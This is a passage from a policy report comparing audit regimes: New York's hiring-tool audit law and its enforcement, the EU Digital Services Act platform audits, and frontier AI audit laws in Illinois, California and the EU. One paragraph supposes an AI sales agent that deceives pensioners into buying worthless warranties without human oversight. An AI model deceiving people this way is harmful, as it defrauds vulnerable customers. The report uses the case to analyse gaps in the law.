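The city could have caught some of these faults. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

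The department might have rejected some of these potential breaches after investigating, but differences of opinion don't easily explain so large a gap. It had not followed its own enforcement workbook when it judged possible violations, and it had not consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help.

The department mostly waited for complaints. It received only two in the period, according to Hoodline (2026). The Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 helpline by calling about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. Fixing the helpline may not produce many more complaints, because a rejected applicant usually cannot tell whether a covered tool was involved.

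The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, DCI Consulting advised employers to prepare for stronger enforcement. DCI sells these audits, so it benefits if employers take that advice.

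Other signs suggest that enforcement could improve. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department with a bigger budget, more staff and a new research division. Its commissioner, Sam Levine, formerly ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (October 2026) reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws.

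The city has done less about the law itself. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026), which covers July 2026 to June 2027, includes no change to the audit rules. New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect the city's own employees. A council bill that Hoodline reported on in May would create an AI oversight office with an online complaints portal.

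More thorough checks should catch employers that post a defective audit. They will do less about employers that say the law doesn't apply to them, unless the department insists on seeing how those employers use their tools. For that reason, the promised interviews and demonstrations are probably the most useful reforms.

### The yearly audits of large platforms

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act covers the same very large platforms and search engines as the rules on researchers' access to data. Each company must pay for a yearly audit of whether it has met its duties under the Act and kept any promises it made in the associated codes of conduct. The duties are the company's own, but many concern algorithms, such as those that recommend or remove posts.

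The auditor examines each duty and gives an opinion that is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is "positive", the auditor recommends changes, and the company has a month to explain how it will make them or why it won't. The company must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it, though it may remove confidential information.

The Act gives auditors the right to relevant data, access to the company's premises and answers to their questions, all of which New York's auditors lack. Under its independence rules, an auditor can't have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous year, must promise not to do so in the following year, and can't be paid according to the result. However, the company still chooses its auditor and may keep the same one for ten years. In Gujarat, a three-year limit on how long pollution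 auditors could work for a plant wasn't enough to make them honest.

Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, examined who would do this work, using the law, companies' consultation responses and the services that audit firms were advertising. They warned that traditional auditors would bring their own standard methods, and that tight deadlines and layers of subcontractors might rule out more ambitious research techniques. They were forecasting, since the platforms did not publish their first reports until late 2024. Large accounting and consulting firms did perform most of the first audits.

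Some of the duties are easy to audit. Platforms must keep a public, searchable archive of the advertisements they show, and an auditor can run a few searches and check whether the right advertisements come up. Others are much harder. Platforms must "diligently identify, analyse and assess" the systemic risks their services create, including risks to democratic processes and public health. Terzis and colleagues point out that the Act does not specify how companies must assess their algorithms for these risks.

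An auditor therefore needs a benchmark for diligence before giving an opinion. The auditor could compare the platform with its competitors, but they may all be careless. It is easier to check whether the platform followed its own definition and procedures, but a positive opinion would then mean that the company did what it said it would do, which isn't quite what the Act requires. Readers can't compare opinions on two platforms unless they know which benchmark each auditor used.

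Unlike New York, the European Union has a regulator that investigates the audited companies, so the audits can be compared with its investigations. The European Commission opened its case against X in December 2023 and sent the company its preliminary findings in July 2024, months before the first audit reports appeared. The audits therefore did not trigger the fine that X received in December 2025.

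That decision found that X obstructed researchers, misled users with its blue ticks about whether an account was verified, and kept an inadequate advertising archive. The duties on advertising and research access are fairly specific, so an auditor's opinion on them can be compared directly with the decision. If the two disagree, the auditor isn't necessarily wrong, because each audit covers a single year and a court can overturn the Commission. The comparison will be less informative for the broad duty to assess risks until the Commission or the courts have ruled on what diligence requires.

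### What the two laws left out

The criterion audit that Lam and colleagues propose is a useful standard for judging both laws. It requires clear public criteria, formal access to the system, trained and accredited auditors, and published results that let readers tell whether the company complied. A law also needs someone to act on the results.

| Requirement | New York's hiring tools | The EU's large platforms |
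|---|---|---|
| Clear criteria | A precise ratio, but employers decide whether the law covers them | Some precise duties, but no agreed benchmark for the broad ones |
| Access | Vendors often hold the data, and the law doesn't bind them | A legal right to data, premises and answers |
| Qualified auditors | No financial stake allowed, but no accreditation | Proven expertise and limits on other paid work, but no accreditation |
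| Publication | A summary on the employer's website, with no central register | The audit report, without confidential passages |
| Enforcement | Mostly in response to complaints, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day | Investigations by the European Commission, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |

Lam and colleagues used New York's Local Law 144 as their worked example, and their company, BABL AI, produced about 16% of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. The framework from Lam and colleagues could make such audits more consistent, for example by setting rules on when an auditor may use test data, but it can't supply the pass mark that the law lacks. An auditor who applies criteria drawn from the law checks whether somebody measured the tool's bias properly, so a badly biased tool could still pass.

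### The first pancake

One person Groves interviewed thought it unfair to criticise New York's law for being imperfect: "without the first pancake, none of the other pancakes would be better". This is partly right, because the law gave auditors a standard test, which most areas of AI still lack. Some auditors also said it had led their clients to adopt wider safeguards they might not otherwise have considered, though auditors have an interest in saying so. Researchers could identify the faults in the audits only because the law had made employers publish the audits.

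But audit regimes don't improve with age alone. Gujarat's pollution audits had been running for more than a decade before researchers intervened to reform them.

The proposals for New York are fairly cheap. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to send every audit to the enforcement agency, which would publish them in one place, in a standard format, and keep the old versions. Groves wants clearer definitions, guaranteed data for auditors, and regulators with the power and staff to inspect companies that haven't complied.

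A register of audits alone would not solve null compliance, because an employer that considers itself exempt would have nothing to file. The city could require every employer that uses hiring software to file a short statement, giving reasons if it believes the law doesn't apply. Failure to file would then be a breach that anyone could spot, and the department could check whether the reasons were true.

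From October 2027, Connecticut's SB5 will require employers to tell applicants about automated hiring tools, but not to audit them. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes SB5 as derived from laws such as New York's. Courts may consider evidence of bias testing when an applicant brings a discrimination claim, so employers will have some reason to test their tools, but no duty to show anyone the results.

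## What do the new laws on frontier AI audits require?

From 2028, Illinois will require the largest frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year, which no other American state does. California has made rules for AI auditors but does not require developers to hire one, and Virginia has ordered a study. The European Union relies on a voluntary code, backed by a regulator that can test models itself. Nearly all of these measures concern developer compliance, and the Illinois audit mainly checks whether a company keeps its own promises.

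| Measure | Whom it binds | What it requires | Who enforces it | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | A yearly independent audit | State attorney general | Audits from 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | A state agency, and auditors who want its approval | Criteria for approving auditors | The agency, which can withdraw approval | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
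| California AB 1405 | Anyone who sells or conducts certain AI audits | Registration, and rules on independence and reports | The same agency | 1 January 2029 |
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Disclosure about outside assessment | Each state's attorney general | January 2026 and January 2027 |
| Virginia HB 797 | A legislative commission | A study of licences for AI auditors | Nobody | A bill is possible in early 2027 |
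| EU code of practice | Companies that sign it | Outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions | European Commission, through the AI Act | Enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| White House accord | Companies that sign it | An outside auditor | Nobody | 31 December 2026 |

### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to a company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

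From 2028 these companies must publish a safety framework for catastrophic risk and comply with it. The Act counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The auditor checks compliance with the section of the Act that contains this duty, which also requires a report with each new model and prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The audit doesn't directly cover the duties to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours and to protect whistleblowers, because they are in other sections.

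If a company released a model before finishing the tests it promised in its framework, the auditor's report must describe the deviation, give the company's reasons and recommend any improvements. The report must also state whether the company "substantially complied" overall, assess its internal controls, explain the audit method, and disclose the auditors' conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs the report.

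The company chooses and pays the auditor, but can't make payment depend on the result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, so Goodfire could not audit Anthropic if Anthropic still owns part of Goodfire. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether free use of a company's models would count. The Act also doesn't limit how many years a company can keep the same auditor. Illinois has adopted none of the four changes that made Gujarat's pollution auditors more honest.

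Auditors get access to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the Act. The company may make them read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The Act doesn't mention interviewing staff or querying a model. An auditor could argue that both are necessary, but a reluctant company could reply that they aren't "materials".

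The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The auditor has no right to publish separately, and the company can bind the auditor to confidentiality.

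More surprisingly, the attorney general also gets the redacted copy. Another section exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from freedom of information requests, so the legislature evidently expected the state to obtain some, perhaps through an investigation. But if the evidence that would prompt an investigation is in a redacted passage, the attorney general would not see it.

Only the attorney general can sue. The maximum penalty, for either skipping the audit or breaking the company's own framework, is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of revenue. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately thorough audit costs $1 million or more, so a company that skipped its first audit might save as much as it risked in penalties. The largest developers would probably worry more about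 the publicity than the penalty.

### California regulates auditors first

Accounts of SB 813 differ because the bill changed so much before it passed. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted text below a summary of an earlier version that would have created a California AI Standards and Safety Commission. The final law instead instructs an existing body, the Government Operations Agency, to write criteria by 1 January 2028 for approving "independent verification organisations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems.

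The law states explicitly that no developer or deployer has to hire an approved organisation. When deciding whether to approve an applicant, the agency must consider whether it has enough technical staff, manages conflicts of interest and is free of the audited company's control. An approved organisation must report each year on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding.

An early draft of the law, collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have given developers of certified models a defence against claims for injury or property damage. Under a later draft, courts would only have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, and the injured person could have rebutted this. Under the enacted law, an audit is relevant but not conclusive evidence in such a case. This change is sensible, because a company paying for legal protection would have had a strong reason to look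 for a lenient certifier.

The companion law creates a public register of auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct, and the agency can investigate the auditor and remove them from the register.

AB 1405 is stricter than the Illinois law about individual auditors. They can't seek or negotiate for a job with the audited company during the audit, and can't work on an audit if they had material responsibility for its subject at that company in the previous 12 months. They also can't audit systems they helped to build. The final text lets them join the company the day after they finish the audit, although an earlier draft would have made them wait 12 months.

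One evaluator in METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, which shows why the rule on job talks is useful. But the rule probably doesn't cover that assessment. It applies to audits of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law, and METR was estimating how much AI had accelerated Anthropic's research.

Licensed accountants must register, but the law treats them as meeting its independence rules if they follow their profession's own standards, and it makes a similar concession for their reports. This avoids duplication, but it may favour large accounting firms over the small technical organisations that now do most evaluations of frontier models.

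Every auditor must give the audited company a report that covers the results, the evidence and any gaps in the auditor's access. The law doesn't require anyone to publish the report or send it to the state. A customer could look up whether the auditor was registered but might never learn what the auditor found.

### Disclosure in two states and a study in a third

California's SB 53 shares its size thresholds and much of its wording with the Illinois law. A company's framework must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and its report on each new model must summarise the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A company that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so. The two audit laws of September 2026 did not change these duties.

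An earlier version of SB 53 would have required a yearly audit of whether each large developer followed its own safety protocol, according to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The results would have gone to the attorney general. Legislators removed this requirement, and they also removed audit duties from a law on companion chatbots.

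New York amended its RAISE Act through S.8828. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the amended Act, California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 share a core template, and only Illinois adds a compulsory audit. The law firm Akerman observes that neither California nor New York had a clear mechanism for verifying that a developer follows its framework. The attorneys general of those two states can sue over a breach only after they learn of it.

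Under Virginia's HB 797, the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science is to recommend how to license independent auditors. Legislators could consider a bill in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

### The European code and the AI Office

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models and reduce the risks. A model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Act doesn't require outside evaluators, but the code of practice, published in July 2025, does for companies that sign its safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only that chapter. Companies that don't sign have to show the Commission in some other way that they comply with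 the Act.

Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model in addition to testing it themselves, with two exceptions. A company doesn't need outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been assessed. It is also excused if it looked early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is realistic because there are few evaluators, but a company might also find none because it offered unattractive terms.

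After release, signatories give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission. The promise not to retaliate protects publication as well as testing, if the evaluators meet five conditions:

- They don't deliberately disrupt the service.
- They don't deliberately misuse confidential user data.
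- They don't use their access to endanger public safety.
- They don't use their findings to threaten anyone.
- They follow the company's disclosure procedure.

That procedure can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. This limit is firmer than the published terms of the embedded evaluations at OpenAI, which let the company request delays.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, also receives more information than the Illinois attorney general does. Signatories send it their safety report on each model and any available reports by outside evaluators. The safety report must be unredacted unless national security law prevents this.

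The duties on developers have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now evaluate a model under Article 92 of the AI Act, either to investigate a systemic risk or to check whether a company has complied when its documents don't settle the question. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and it can request access to the model, including its source code. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

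An expert appointed under Article 92 would be in a much better position than an Illinois auditor, because the company would have no say in the appointment. But the Commission may choose whether to use these powers, and they do not require a yearly inspection.

### The White House accord and federal law

Reuters reported on 3 December that by 31 December six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) would hire the outside auditors they had promised the president in the White House accord. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start before they have those standards to audit against. The accord is voluntary, so a company that missed the deadline would not break any law.

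In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of a stronger federal proposal, the Great American AI Act. According to the California committee's analysis, a federal centre would license verification organisations, and each large frontier developer would have to retain one twice a year. Auditors would have access to staff as well as records. They would also assess whether a company's framework was adequate, which Illinois doesn't require.

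Illinois's emergency management agency can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as equivalent to the state's requirements, and a developer may then comply with that instead. The federal document must require independent audits at least as strict in substance as the state's. A voluntary accord would probably not qualify. A developer that chose the federal standard and then broke it would be violating Illinois law.

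The Trump administration has also tried to stop states from regulating AI separately. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and called for proposed federal legislation to override them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but a court could strike one down, and Congress could override it. A company therefore has to decide how much to spend on preparing for 2028 without knowing whether the Illinois duty will still be law by then.

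### Promises kept, laws broken

The Illinois Act's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be theft by false pretence if a human did it, but only if the damage exceeds $1 billion in a single incident. An AI agent that lied to pensioners to sell them worthless warranties for $20,000 each would have to make more than 50,000 sales to exceed that threshold. Below it, an auditor has no duty to look for the fraud and could correctly report that the developer had substantially complied.

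Discrimination, privacy violations and copyright infringement fall outside the definition at any scale, unless they are part of one of the listed catastrophes. A company could go further than the Act requires and commit in its framework to testing for, say, unlawful discrimination. The auditor would then presumably check that the company ran the tests. But companies have little reason to add commitments that will be audited.

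Companies may have a reason to promise less in their frameworks. The Act lists ten subjects that a framework must address but mostly leaves the company to decide what to do about each. A company can easily break a promise to "complete these six tests before release", but it is almost impossible to break a promise to "consider appropriate testing". The company has to publish and justify any material change, so a careful reader could spot a weakened promise, but the auditor doesn't have to object to it.

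California came closer to auditing conduct. In June 2026, a draft of SB 813 defined covered audits to include those that verified "whether the AI system or model complies with applicable state law". On a natural reading, an auditor could have tested whether a hiring tool discriminated or a sales agent lied. A later draft referred to minimum safety, efficacy, reliability or security requirements. The enacted version refers only to the internal controls, processes or systems needed for compliance, and explicitly doesn't require an organisation to audit compliance with state law to get the agency's approval.

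Auditing controls is reasonable because an auditor can't test every situation an agent will meet, but can check whether the company looks for unlawful behaviour, records complaints and fixes what it finds. Good controls should also keep working after the auditor leaves. But well-organised controls don't guarantee lawful results, just as a New York employer could satisfy the hiring law with an audit that showed a large gap between groups.

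Europe's code has a similar gap. In its copyright chapter, signatories agree to respect robots.txt when they collect training data and to reduce the risk of infringing outputs. But the commitment to use outside evaluators is in a different chapter, which focuses on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. An outsider could test the copyright promises the way Ahmed and colleagues tested four companies' models, but the code does not require a company to invite anyone to do so.

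Article 92 of the AI Act might partly fill this gap by letting the AI Office evaluate a model to check whether its developer complies with the Act. The Act requires developers to have a policy for respecting EU copyright law. If experts extracted most of a novel from a model, that would be evidence that the policy was failing, although the Act regulates the policy and not each output.

### The arguments over compulsory audits

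Opponents mostly argue that the audits are premature. The Illinois bill requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase familiar from accounting. In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, testimony against the bill for the technology trade association NetChoice, Bos (2026) objected that no such standards exist for frontier AI safety. There is also no body to certify the auditors. The trade group CTA added that there were too few qualified auditors, and CCIA's *Veto Request Illinois SB 315* (2026) asked the governor to reject the bill.

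The timing partly supports this objection. Illinois's audit duty begins on the day California's criteria for verification organisations are due, and a year before California's register must open. But accountants already have standards for checking whether a company has followed a stated procedure, and AB 1405 accepts those standards for AI audits. They would work quite well for checking whether a test took place, but would help less with a phrase such as "meaningful human oversight", which Bos also criticised and which remains in the Act.

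Some of Bos's other objections no longer apply or never fully applied. Bos objected to a ban on deploying models that pose "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and to a definition of risks to children, but the enacted law contains neither. Bos also warned that start-ups would suffer most, but no start-up has to commission an audit until its group's revenue passes $500 million.

In August 2025, BSA (2025) opposed an earlier draft of California's AB 1405, arguing that AI auditing was immature, that the bill and a related one would cut short the development of global standards, and that impact assessments were a better tool. The final law partly addresses the first two objections by postponing registration until 2029 and asking auditors to follow widely recognised standards where suitable ones exist.

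An impact assessment is usually a company's own account of what its system might do and how the company will limit the harm. It can be more detailed than anything an outsider could write, but readers have to trust the company. Audits and impact assessments work better together, since the assessment gives an auditor claims to check.

TechNet, another trade association, told the California committee that separate state schemes would leave companies with conflicting rules. It pointed to a proposal in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut. The worry is reasonable, because Illinois accepts equivalent federal rules but has no provision for accepting another state's. California is more flexible because SB 813 requires the agency to accept similar audits done for other purposes where practicable.

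Supporters answer the complaint about missing standards by trying to create them. The California committee concluded that the main obstacle to compulsory audits was uncertainty over who may conduct them, what standards apply, and how to keep auditors independent. SB 813 and AB 1405 address much of this before any audit becomes compulsory. Several of the same industry groups opposed these bills too, so the demand that standards come first looks partly like a way to delay.

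The Transparency Coalition, which advised legislators on the bills, compares AI auditors to the accounting firms that verify large companies' finances. It notes that one fraud can destroy an auditor, as Enron's destroyed Arthur Andersen. But that threat didn't prevent Enron's fraud. Illinois has no equivalent of the board that now inspects financial auditors, and its Act contains no penalty for careless auditors.

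OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill. Their support weakens the claim that no developer could comply, though large companies can afford an audit more easily than a smaller rival that has just crossed the revenue threshold. A framework Anthropic published in June 2026 went further than Illinois requires by asking that outside evaluators publish their own review of the company's risk report, including whether its redactions were appropriate, and be free to criticise how the company had treated them.

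### Where academics fit in

SB 813 is the only one of the American laws to name academic institutions as possible auditors. It also lists them among the groups the agency should consult as appropriate. The abandoned commission would have reserved a seat for an academic with experience in AI safety research. The working groups that replaced it must include engineers from competing AI companies, as well as AI safety experts, who need not work at universities.

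AB 1405 defines an auditor as a "person, partnership, or corporation", which probably includes a university. A university team that audited a company's controls would have to register, pay a yearly fee and keep its records for at least ten years. Researchers who test a chatbot through an ordinary account are examining its behaviour, not the company's controls, so they should be able to continue without registering. It would help if the agency confirmed this in its regulations, because a cautious university lawyer might otherwise advise against such testing.

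The Illinois Act doesn't exclude universities from conducting audits, but its ban on financial interests might, for example, prevent a university whose endowment holds shares in Google's parent company from auditing Google. The Act is more helpful to academics who want to test an unreleased model. Sharing a model mainly for research or evaluation doesn't count as deploying it, so a developer can give researchers early access without first publishing the report that a release requires.

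Europe gives academics the most official role. The AI Act creates a scientific panel of independent experts, which can prompt an evaluation by alerting the AI Office to a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint panel members to carry out evaluations. Academics can also apply for free access under the code, though each company sets its own criteria for accepting them. None of these texts gives academics a right to companies' internal data comparable to their right to data from large platforms under the Digital Services Act.
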